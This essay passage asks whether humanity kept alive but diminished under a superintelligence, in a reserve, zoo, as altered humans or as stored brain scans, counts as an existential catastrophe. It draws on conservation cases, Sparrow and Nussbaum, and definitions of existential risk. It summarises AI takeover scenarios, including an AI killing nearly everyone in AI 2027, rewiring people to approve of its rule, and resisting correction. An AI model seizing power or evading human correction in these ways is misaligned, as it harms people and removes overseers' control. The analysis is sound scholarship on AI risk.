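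The comparison with ants is slightly unfair to Christiano. Among eight billion people, someone is willing to pay for almost anything, including the welfare of ants, and he expects a similar variety of preferences inside a single AI. One of his main disagreements with Soares is whether AI minds are that varied.

Greenblatt lists cases in which a slight preference for human survival wouldn't be enough. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that none could risk slowing down. Or an AI might never act on so small a priority, as often happens with people and organisations.

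The argument that keeping humanity alive would take few resources is strongest for the bottom rows of the table. An AI willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to people could run them as uploads, but keeping the Earth might take up to a thousand times as much. If the AI only wanted humanity to exist, it would have no reason to keep the Earth, however much it could devote to people. It would keep forests and open country only if it cared whether people had them.

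Conservationists face a similar choice between frozen cells, captive herds and wild ones. Protecting animals in the wild doesn't always cost the most money, because elephants on a savanna find their own food, but it uses land that other people want. Similarly, an AI that preserved the Earth would mostly be giving up materials, sunlight and time that it could use for something else.

The table leaves out self-government because allowing it would mainly create a risk for the AI, rather than use up its resources. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. A commenter answered that an AI would have the resources for several superintelligent guards per human. That is probably true, and keeping people alive would then take few resources, but everyone would be under permanent guard. If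 leaving people free to run their own affairs gave the AI even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, its expected loss would be a millionth of its resources, at least a thousand times what it would use to keep the Earth habitable.

### Reserve, zoo, altered humans, stored minds

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines something like a nature reserve, where humans serve ants. The ants stand in for humanity and the humans for a superintelligence. In one version, the humans may not alter anthills or move ants off the Earth. The humans fill other planets with laboratories and guard the ants against new diseases, meteorites and volcanic eruptions. The ants are safe, but they never learn that other planets exist. They might have liked to settle some of those planets, even in slightly different anthills, but the humans'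 rules forbid it.

In another version, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans know. It decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Nobody can check this decision with the ants, because the ants don't know what light speed is. Conitzer assumes throughout that the humans really are serving the ants, so humanity could end up in a reserve even if its engineers succeeded in building an AI that served people.

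A reserve can also preserve too much. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if those values come to suit the people living under them badly. The mustard seeds from before the Californian drought were also suited to earlier conditions, but they could evolve again once somebody planted them.

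The physicist Max Tegmark included a zoo among the 12 futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises his zookeeper as an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. An AI is also in charge in two of his other futures. Under a benevolent dictator, everyone knows that the AI enforces strict rules, and most people approve. A protector god hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that let them feel in control. The AI has overwhelming power in all three futures, so the main difference is how people feel about their situation.

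Tegmark also asked the public which future they preferred and who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and reported on the first 14,866 respondents in *Superintelligence survey* (2017). The respondents had chosen to take a questionnaire that accompanied a book about AI, so their answers are poor evidence of what most people would accept.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), includes both altered humans and stored minds. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing to build more powerful AI. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the world's industry and finds people in its way. It kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases, and drones hunt down the rest. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival.

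In one ending of "AI 2027", laboratories and data centres cover the Earth by 2035. Bioengineered creatures that resemble humans sit in office-like rooms, reading about the AI's progress and excitedly approving of it. They are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". The only other traces of the old world are in a memory bank, which holds the genomes of people, animals and plants, and brain scans of the people and animals.

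A census that counted these creatures as people could show a healthy population, even though they are further from humanity than a hatchery steelhead is from a wild one. Greenblatt's definition of death covers a related case, in which an AI changes people into someone extremely different without their informed consent. He would therefore say that an AI that took over and rewired everyone to approve of the takeover had killed everyone, even though every body was still alive.

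He also counts uploading as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection. Running uploads can at least think and act, and could perhaps form a society, though it might not be a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that leaves digitised people to themselves, and the first person to master their simulated world becomes its permanent dictator.

Stored scans are in a worse position. ICARDA's seeds came back from Svalbard because the organisation that deposited them still existed and wanted them. In *AI 2027*, nobody outside the AI is left to ask for the scans back. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe one way such records might be used. An AI could sell a copy of Earth's records to distant aliens, who might run the people in a kind of alien zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity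 goes on living after a superintelligence, but they don't consider it a happy one.

### Would a kind keeper still be a master?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow took up Minsky's remark in 2023 and argued that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster for human freedom. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are free only if they are secure from arbitrary power.

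On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A democratic government can avoid dominating its citizens because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to restrain it. People would therefore do as they liked only as long as the AI let them. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets" and concludes that the AI would dominate people however well it treated them.

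Sparrow expects this to affect daily life even if the AI never interfered. People would have a strong incentive to please it, much as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans if its displeasure could upset them. Pettit's test for equal standing is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks nobody could do that with a superintelligence.

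One reply is that an AI that could never want to harm people would not dominate them. If the AI could want to harm people but never would, Sparrow thinks they would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if its wishes changed. If its design made harmful wishes impossible, he accepts that human freedom might survive. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine limited in this way would count as an agent.

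He also sees a danger in fixing an AI's motives, because its idea of people's interests might gradually diverge from theirs. This seems to be the stronger objection. People under an AI that couldn't want to harm them would be safe from its whims, but they couldn't correct its mistakes about what was good for them. An AI that let people change its goals would meet more of Pettit's conditions than one that merely meant well. Yudkowsky and Soares think this willingness to accept correction would be hard to preserve as an AI became more capable.

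A second reply is that people already depend on powers they can't resist. No individual can overthrow a modern state, and a few governments could kill hundreds of millions of people with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017, in a general criticism of Pettit, that even popular control of the state leaves each person exposed to the combined power of everyone else. If that is domination, nobody has ever been free of it, and an AI would introduce nothing new.

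Simpson's argument makes complete freedom from domination look unattainable, but the degree of domination can still vary greatly. A government needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. It also consists of people whom others can sue, shame, persuade or vote out. After 1890, the Plains nations had no hope of defeating the United States by force, yet they regained some of their powers through courts and Congress. An AI with its own robots and factories would need nobody's cooperation, and people could appeal only to the AI itself.

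Sparrow doesn't settle how much people should give up to avoid domination. He allows that there might be circumstances in which they should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see this as a threat. A parent whose child was dying might well choose a kind AI keeper that had a cure. Sparrow considers the danger to freedom a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

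Some people in power now also want humans to keep control, although they draw different conclusions. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On the same day OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that people must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future".

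Altman and Brockman come close to Sparrow's view of friendly AI. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. But they want to keep building more capable systems, with limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. This would answer Sparrow only if people could still overrule the AI after each change.

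## What the cases share and where they differ: a test by capabilities

Sparrow's objection to a kind superintelligence is about what people would be free to do, however they felt about it. Supporters of the capabilities approach similarly judge any life by what the individual is really able to do and be, rather than by income or happiness. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the approach around 1980. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum built it into a theory of justice, which she later extended to animals.

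Both were unhappy with judging countries by average income. In Clearer Thinking's *The capabilities approach to welfare* (2023), a podcast interview, Nussbaum recalls that South Africa under apartheid used to top tables of developing countries, although about 90 per cent of its people were doing very badly. The number of animals in a herd can be just as misleading about how well they live.

### Fasting and starving

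Sen's best-known example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They eat equally little, so they have the same "functioning", the term for what someone actually does or is. But the person who is fasting could eat and the starving person couldn't, so their capabilities differ. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) argues that governments should secure capabilities and let adults decide whether to use them. For example, a state should make sure that people can practise a religion but not require them to.

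She also separates skills from opportunities. Someone may have learned to argue about politics in a country that jails its critics, and someone else may have the right to speak but no education. Neither has the full capability, which requires both the skill and the conditions for using it.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health, including enough food and shelter.
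3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from violence, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, with an education and freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and form attachments.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it.
7. Affiliation: living with others and having their respect.
8. Other species: living in contact with animals, plants and nature.
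9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political (taking part in decisions) and material (holding property and seeking work).

In her view, a just society brings every person above a threshold in all ten capabilities. Each nation sets its own thresholds, within limits. More of one capability can't make up for too little of another, so a government can't offset censorship with better hospitals. Sen uses neither a fixed list nor a threshold, because his main aim is to compare how well people live in different places.

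### Each species by its own standard

Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that animals can suffer injustice too. She judges this by the characteristic life of the animal's species. In *The Moral Status of Animals* (2006), a summary of the argument, she explains that a chimpanzee without human language lacks nothing, because it communicates perfectly well with other chimpanzees. A child with a mental disability, however, may be cut off from much of human life, so society owes that child extra help. She also thinks "comfortable immobility" would be wrong for a horse or an elephant even if the animal felt no pain.

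*Justice for Animals* (2023) develops this into a full theory. Its central claim, which Chicago magazine's *Bless the Beasts* quotes, is that every sentient creature should get the chance to live well in its own species' way. A sentient creature has its own point of view and can feel pleasure and pain. Only individuals have claims to justice. Nussbaum accepts that the survival of a species may matter for science or beauty, but she considers it a matter of justice only because of the harm that extinction usually does to living animals.

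In the podcast interview, she calls zoos unethical for elephants, large marine mammals and most large predators. Apes are a mixed case, since the chimpanzees on a large island at Arnhem in the Netherlands could live much as chimpanzees do. She thinks some smaller animals can do adequately, and she doesn't want to abolish all zoos. Her distinction between species fits the evidence on pacing, in which polar bears did far worse than red foxes. But judging an animal by its species' way of life requires knowing how the species lives, and she says that parrots need little company, which is wrong for the many that live in flocks.

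Her views reached a court in the case of Happy, the Bronx Zoo elephant. Nussbaum (2021), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Martha C. Nussbaum in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants*, cites the elephant expert Joyce Poole, who saw Happy do only five things, of which two, dusting herself and eating grass, were natural. Zoo officials said Happy was healthy and well adjusted. Nussbaum replied that adequate care isn't the same as thriving. The court ruled against Happy. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the case, reports that she died at the zoo in May 2026 at the age of 55. That was a long life for an Asian elephant, but Nussbaum's complaint was about the lack of company, movement and play.

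### Ten cases compared

Freedom, welfare, culture and self-government each correspond to part of Nussbaum's list. Population size does not belong on it, because the list covers only what an individual can do or be.

| Case | Numbers | Freedom | Welfare | Culture | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Père David's deer and Socorro dove | Deer over 9,000; dove still captive | Partial for deer, little for doves | Little known | Little known | Does not apply |
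| Frozen rhino and ferret cells | Two rhinos left; ferrets breeding | Does not apply to cells | Does not apply to cells | Not stored | Does not apply |
| Crop seeds | Nearly all of Aleppo's samples saved | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Hatchery steelhead | Boosted by hatcheries | Regained after a year | Little known | Little known | Does not apply |
| Regent honeyeater | Under 300 in the wild | Regained on release | Uncertain after release | Full song survives through zoos | Does not apply |
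| Zoo elephants and polar bears | Zoos have relied on imports | Very little | Good food and care, but pacing | Reduced in small groups | Does not apply |
| California condor | Growing only with releases | High | Frequent lead poisoning | Partly lost, partly rebuilt | Does not apply |
| Eyak and Myaamia | Myaamia speakers growing; Eyak almost none | Free to speak again | Not measured | Myaamia back in some homes | Miami direct their revival |
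| Bison nations | Recovered | Largely regained | Incomes still lower | Damaged, partly revived | Partly regained |
| Humanity under a superintelligence | From none to billions | Up to the AI | Could be high | Up to the AI | None unless people can overrule it |

Nussbaum might dispute some of the entries for self-government. In The New Republic's *Martha Nussbaum’s Case for Animal Rights*, she rejects the idea that animals are merely "passive citizens" and points out that apes negotiate conflicts and teach their young how to behave. A keeper who splits up such a group takes away something like self-rule. But no animal in the table can contest the rules of its zoo.

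### What came back

Population size was the easiest thing to recover. The deer recovered from 18 animals because people bred them and protected them from whatever had killed the rest. Lost gene versions came back only when someone had kept a copy outside the living population, as San Diego did with Willa's cells.

Releasing an animal gives it opportunities but no skills. The crows released on Hawaiʻi Island had no elders to teach them about the hawk. A honeyeater that has learned the full song in an aviary has the skill but lacks the opportunities until someone releases it. Lost skills returned when there was still a teacher, such as Taronga's two wild males, or a usable record. People can learn from written records, which is why the Myaamia language could return after decades without a speaker. Whatever nobody recorded or passed on, such as the language of the last man of his people in Rondônia,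 has not come back.

The Plains nations regained some political powers because their own governments had survived and could use the courts and Congress, but they haven't regained the Black Hills.

Because Nussbaum focuses on individuals, her approach identifies another loss that a recovery can't reverse. The children who died at Carlisle gained nothing when their nations later grew, and a better enclosure for the next polar bear doesn't help the one that paced for 20 years.

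All these recoveries needed someone willing and able to act, sometimes the people who had suffered the loss and sometimes outsiders such as zookeepers. If a superintelligence held all the power, the only outsider able to help humanity might be the AI that had diminished it.

### A comfortable reserve

Suppose a superintelligence keeps a million people on a large, beautiful reserve. It feeds and houses them, cures their diseases, teaches their children and stops them from hurting each other. They may marry whom they like, say what they like and spend their days as they choose. The AI alone decides where the borders are, how many people may live there, and what they may build or study. Nobody can leave, vote on its decisions or appeal against them.

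The reserve clearly provides for life and bodily health, probably better than any country does today. It also meets the standard for emotions, play and other species, because residents can love, grieve, play and walk in the woods.

It provides three other capabilities only in part. Residents are safe from assault, but bodily integrity also includes free movement, and a population limit would restrict their choices about having children. They are well educated, except in subjects the AI forbids, such as how to build another AI. They have friends and equal standing with their neighbours. But Nussbaum's account of affiliation also includes protection for political speech and assembly, which the AI could withdraw at any time.

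The reserve gives its residents no political control. It also fails to give them material control, because property is a claim that others must honour, and no court could make the AI honour a resident's claim to a house.

Practical reason is harder to judge, since residents can plan a marriage, a garden or a lifetime of study, but only within limits they had no part in setting. Nussbaum says that people who are well nourished but have no say in planning their own health and nutrition receive care "the way we take care of infants". She thinks practical reason should shape all the other capabilities, so by her standard, the residents' lack of say means that even their food and medicine fall short of what they are owed.

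A reliably kind AI would make up for some of this. Nussbaum adopts Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit's idea of capability security, which means that people can count on keeping what they have. Her example is Vasanti, an Indian woman whose brothers lent her money but could have called in the loan at any time. A later loan from a women's organisation was secure as long as she kept up the payments. An AI whose goals could never change might offer more security than any constitution, but residents would still have no say in what it secured for them.

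Nussbaum does not let more of one capability make up for another that falls below the threshold, so the reserve is unjust however good its hospitals are. Life there could still be well worth living. Billions of people under authoritarian governments lack political control, and many of them have good lives in other respects.

### The contented captive

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse, would see nothing wrong with the reserve if everyone in it were happy. The usual reply appeals to adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* notes that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope.

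Sen often cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were generally more deprived. The widows may have stopped expecting good health or been reluctant to complain, but either way their answers were a poor guide to their health.

Nussbaum's court brief makes the same argument about animals. It describes Shirley and Jenny, two former circus elephants who met again at a Tennessee sanctuary after 22 years apart. Shirley quickly began to act as Jenny's mother. Nobody could have seen that capacity in an elephant living alone, so calm behaviour in a cage is weak evidence that the animal needs nothing more.

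Hedonists can accept all of this. If captives would be happier elsewhere, hedonism already gives a reason to free them. The difficult case is a captive who would be no happier outside. In that case, Nussbaum needs her further claim that options have value in themselves. The claim is plausible for people, who make plans and can resent having others make plans for them, but it is less clear for fish.

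Relying on contentment also has a practical problem, whether or not hedonism is true. A superintelligence could change what people want, so their happiness wouldn't show that it was treating them well. In *AI 2027*, for example, the bioengineered creatures approve excitedly of everything the AI does.

Adaptation can also be an excuse for ignoring people. An official who thinks a community has merely grown used to its way of life may feel entitled to change it, as happened with the boarding schools. A preference deserves more trust when the person knows the alternatives and could choose them. The Sioux nations know how much money they could have for the Black Hills, and they still refuse it after more than a century without the land.

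### Wild lives that fail the test

Wild animals starve, catch diseases and get eaten, so many of their lives would fall below Nussbaum's thresholds too. She agrees, and argues in a December 2022 essay in The New York Review of Books that nature is cruel. She also argues that no wild place remains outside human control, so people can choose only between kinds of stewardship. She describes a bird sanctuary outside Wellington, New Zealand, where a high barrier keeps out rats and cats but the birds can leave freely.

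Her standard, then, is a good life for that kind of animal, which may be better than the lives of most of its wild relatives. This makes her view consistent, but it also means that a critic of a zoo has to show that the animal could realistically live better somewhere else, rather than just point to the wild. The Wellington sanctuary supports the critics because it shows that people can sometimes protect animals without confining them.

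Stewardship for one species can harm another. Nussbaum approves of spraying for tsetse flies in African reserves, and a reader, Perry Link, wrote to ask how she would weigh the flies' interests. Her theory lets her answer him only if insects aren't sentient. She thinks they probably aren't, but scientists haven't settled the question.

Capabilities can also conflict within a single life. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, a review of the book, gives the example of keeping a cat indoors for its safety. Condors face the same conflict, since those that wander furthest from the release sites swallow more lead. When every choice pushes someone below a threshold, Nussbaum recommends looking for a change that removes the conflict. Poor parents in the Indian state of Kerala needed their children's wages, so the state offered flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more than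 the wages. Persuading hunters to use copper bullets would similarly let condors roam without being poisoned.

### Whose list is it?

Some critics think Nussbaum's list describes the good life as a liberal professor sees it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports the philosopher Alison Jaggar's objection that she pays too little attention to unequal power. That matters here because the list has to be interpreted, and the poorest people are rarely the ones who interpret it.

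Nussbaum replies that the list is a proposal, open to challenge, and that each nation can fill in the details. She drew partly on the constitutions of India and South Africa, which she thinks recorded the voices of people who had been dominated. People are also free not to use a capability. But in the podcast interview she admits to "a strong status quo bias, because I made this list".

The people of North Sentinel Island are a good test of these replies. They have no modern medicine and no schools that teach reading or science, both of which the list mentions. But they control their own daily lives and have made it clear that they want no visitors. Nussbaum can say that they need only have the option of using schools and clinics, but outsiders can't offer that option without the contact the islanders refuse. Her replies work best for people who can join the argument about what belongs on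 the list.

### Species and peoples as wholes

Undark's *The Case Against Animal Individualism* (2023) objects to Nussbaum's focus on individual animals when wild populations have shrunk so far. By one estimate it cites, humans now weigh nearly ten times as much as all wild mammals combined. On Nussbaum's view, if the last two northern white rhinos died peacefully of old age, their subspecies would end without any further injustice. Her view also implies that whether AC-9, the last wild condor, was treated justly couldn't depend on what his capture did for the species.

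She can answer part of this objection, because individuals often need a group. An elephant can't have an elephant's social life without a herd, and a young honeyeater needs older males to copy. Concern for individuals is therefore a reason to protect animal cultures and keep groups together, but a much weaker reason to preserve genetic diversity for animals that won't be born for another 200 years.

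The same reply works better for peoples. A language needs at least two speakers, and nobody can be self-governing alone. In 2002 Sen called such things "socially dependent individual capabilities", because they belong to individuals but exist only among other people. The economist Frances Stewart went further in 2005, arguing that groups need assessing in their own right, since membership affects people's well-being and shapes what they value. David Schlosberg and David Carruthers (2010) used Indigenous struggles over land in Arizona and Chile to argue that a community itself has capabilities, such as the ability to continue its way of life.

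Nussbaum has a good reason to resist this, because governments that treated the family as a single unit overlooked what happened to the women in it, and a people can mistreat its members too. Sen's version avoids that danger but still counts the loss of a language or a government as a serious harm to each person who wanted it. It also leaves people free to give up a tradition, as the Dahalo speaker Ladefoged met was content to do.

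On either Nussbaum's or Sen's version, a group can end without injustice if its members freely choose that. The same would be true of humanity if everyone alive had all ten capabilities and nobody wanted children. Anyone who thinks this would still be terrible needs a reason that doesn't depend on wrongs to living individuals.

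## Whether permanent diminishment is an existential catastrophe

Writers on existential risk argue that humanity's end would be regrettable because of the future it would prevent, even apart from any wrong to living individuals. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Writers disagree about how much of that future must be lost, and therefore about whether a humanity that survives in diminished form has suffered an existential catastrophe.

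Three imagined futures help compare the definitions. In the first, a superintelligence keeps 10,000 contented people in a reserve. In the second, eight billion people live on Earth under an AI guardian that nobody can ever remove, though they run their private lives as they like. In the third, an AI stores humanity's genomes and brain scans and never revives anyone. In all three, we assume for now that the AI does nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

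### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe counts only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give an example that this definition handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins the harvests and everyone dies. The eruption ends humanity, but the regime has already done most of the damage. Similarly, if Najin and Fatu, the last two northern white rhinos, die of old age, their deaths will complete an extinction that had earlier causes.

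The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already defined existential risk more broadly in *Existential Risks* (2002), as a threat that would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four groups. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a stage with abilities far beyond today's. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. The reserve and the guardianship would both be crunches if the AI kept people roughly as they are now.

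In 2013 Bostrom changed the second half of his definition to the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also regrouped the outcomes into extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it but wastes most of the opportunity; and subsequent ruination, in which humanity makes a good start and then permanently ruins it. The guardianship would be stagnation if the AI withheld advanced technology, and possibly flawed realisation if it shared the technology but kept nearly everything else for itself.

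Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He groups these catastrophes by whether they permanently leave a world without people, a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with a civilisation stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia).

A reserve could be a dystopia in Ord's sense even if its inhabitants are content. *Dystopia*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, explains that he divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the inhabitants want to live there. Even a world no worse than today's could qualify. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's view that permanently freezing the current state would be a catastrophe if humanity could have achieved far more. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate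 their child, who doesn't suffer at the time but may lose most of what life could have offered.

Ord leaves the threshold vague, but he means that most of the potential has gone and very little remains. The 10,000 people in the reserve clearly fall below that threshold, and the stored minds are effectively extinct. The guardianship is harder to classify because the answer depends on how good a future people could have had. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia even if everyone on Earth lived as well as the luckiest people in rich countries do now. Someone who thinks eight billion good lives are about as much as anyone should want would disagree.

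### Outcomes and prospects

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say it isn't one, since people should try just as hard to avoid such a regime as an existential catastrophe. But if humanity later escaped, it would be odd to call the regime an existential catastrophe, because the loss wouldn't have been permanent.

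They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. By this definition, the regime's takeover is one catastrophe, and losing the last chance of escape is another. If people do escape, that is an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

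Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) compares this approach with alternatives. She distinguishes judging an event by its outcome from judging it by the prospects it leaves. Judged by outcome, helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe if the delay changed who was later born and one of those people became a permanent dictator, even though nobody could have foreseen it. She finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong, since it wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping strangers.

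The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the stored minds. Storage is as bad as extinction if we judge it by outcome, because nobody is ever revived. If we judge it by prospects, how bad it is depends on how likely revival was when the AI made the scans. If there was a good chance of revival, the larger loss might come centuries later, when the last readable copy decayed.

Greaves also asks what "potential" means. If it meant the best future still possible, it would hardly ever shrink, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. In her example, a dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, so the best possible future is as good as before, yet nearly everyone would call the takeover a catastrophe. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible would leave out many of the disasters people worry about, because those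 happen when humanity acts unwisely. She argues that potential therefore amounts to expected value, and that it is clearer to use that term.

She prefers to define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity, calculated using the probabilities that the available evidence supports. She measures the fraction against what would be lost if everyone died at once and painlessly, and suggests a threshold of 90 per cent, though she thinks 50 would also be reasonable.

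Greaves also separates causing a loss from revealing one. Suppose people in a reserve believe the AI will release them some day, then discover that it never will. Their expectations collapse on the day of the discovery, but the catastrophe happened when the AI took away their chance to leave. She therefore asks what an event would cause, rather than what it would be evidence of.

### How the verdict depends on earlier odds

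If expected value is the measure, the same reserve can be a catastrophe or no loss at all. Let a full future be worth 1,000, the reserve 1 and extinction 0. Suppose that beforehand humanity had a chance p of a full future and would otherwise have died out. The share of expected value lost in a future worth v is

1 − v / (1,000 × p)

If the chance of a full future was 50 per cent, the expected value was 500, and a reserve worth 1 is a loss of 99.8 per cent. If the chance was 0.1 per cent, the expected value was only 1, so the reserve is no loss. The table also includes the stored minds, valued at 0, and the guardianship, valued at 100, a number chosen only for illustration.

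| Earlier chance of a full future | Expected value before | Reserve (1) | Guardianship (100) | Stored minds (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | Loses 99.8% | Loses 80% | Loses everything |
| 10% | 100 | Loses 99% | No change | Loses everything |
| 1% | 10 | Loses 90% | Gains tenfold | Loses everything |
| 0.1% | 1 | No change | Gains a hundredfold | Loses everything |

Even a pessimist who gave humanity a 5 per cent chance of a full future should call the reserve a catastrophe, because it would lose 98 per cent of the expected value. The same pessimist should welcome the guardianship, because it would double the expected value. An optimist who put the chance at 50 per cent would call the guardianship a catastrophe at Greaves's lower threshold but not at her higher one. Two people who agree on what the guardianship would be like and how much each future is worth can therefore disagree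 about whether it is a catastrophe.

Some people also think more is at stake than these numbers reflect. On a strict count of good lives, the guardianship is worth 800,000 times as much as the reserve at any moment, and a future spread across the universe is worth far more still. A civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies. Even if Earth's population counted for as much as a whole galaxy's, the guardianship would mean losing at least 90 per cent of expected value, unless the chance of a full future beforehand was below one in 400 million.

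A humanity with a lower chance of a full future has less to lose. If an earlier event cut that chance from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent, that event was the catastrophe. An AI takeover would probably work in the same way. Suppose an AI has seized all power and is equally likely to kill everyone or set up the reserve. The expected value has already fallen to 0.5, and choosing the reserve doubles it. The takeover is then the catastrophe, and the reserve is good news for the survivors. Whether the reserve counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on the date from which we measure.

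### When losing control is the loss

Other writers ask who is in charge rather than how much value is left. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four possible results of AI becoming extremely powerful. The first is extinction. The second is near-extinction, in which the human population stays drastically smaller for thousands of years. In the third, loss of autonomy, people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In the fourth, loss of control, AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

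"AI Survival Stories" treats the first three as existential and leaves out the fourth. By its definition, the reserve is a catastrophe because 10,000 people is near-extinction, while the guardianship seems to be survival. The paper describes four main ways humanity might survive. The science may prove too hard, people may ban dangerous research, AI systems' goals may not lead them to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. The third includes stories in which AI rules the Earth but leaves people to flourish in "a kind of wildlife refuge", or runs the world's government and otherwise leaves them alone.

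The line between autonomy and control is hard to draw for a whole people. Under the guardian, each person can choose a career and a spouse, but humanity doesn't control its own destiny, and Cappelen and colleagues count such control as part of autonomy. They say that readers may substitute their own terms, and that a stricter notion of doom makes doom less likely. The choice of terms could therefore greatly change a reader's estimate of the danger, even if the future they expect stays the same.

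In *Defending Alignment*, a published reply, Svarc accepts Cappelen and colleagues' definition but disputes how likely destruction is. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that AI systems would have goals that conflict with people's, and that power is useful for nearly any goal. Svarc answers that countries also have conflicting goals, and that this alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. Svarc adds that the usefulness of power doesn't show how much of it an AI would seek. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more.

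Svarc is right that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. But an AI could want enough power to rule people permanently without wanting to wipe them out. Both sides leave loss of control out of the definition, so their dispute doesn't settle how likely the guardianship is.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues treat humanity's permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe and argue that it could happen without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have fewer ways to pressure them. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it. Such a gradual loss would be hard to fit into a definition that requires a single event, though Convergence Analysis argues that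 an existential catastrophe can be slow and need not look catastrophic at the time.

Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks current AI development is likely to lead to a gentler outcome, in which people live as well as modest resources allow but AI systems keep almost all of the reachable universe. Nesov points out that people let species die out when saving them is costly, and that farm animals suffer because people get something out of them. A mature superintelligence would need few of its resources to keep humanity alive and would have no use for people, so it would have no practical reason to treat them badly. Nesov's argument, like Christiano's, relies on the AI caring at least slightly about people.

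For Nesov, the lasting loss is of resources. People could never grow into minds as capable as the leading AIs, and in the very distant future their small share of matter and energy would run out sooner. Nesov doesn't count rule by a superintelligence as the loss, on the assumption that one would govern even if everything went well. Sparrow objects to any master that people can't remove, and would still object if the AI gave them half the galaxies.

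### People alive today

Nesov's argument supports patience. At the rate Ord estimated, about one part in five million of the reachable universe would become unreachable during a thousand-year pause. That loss is tiny compared with keeping the rest, but not for the people who would die during the pause.

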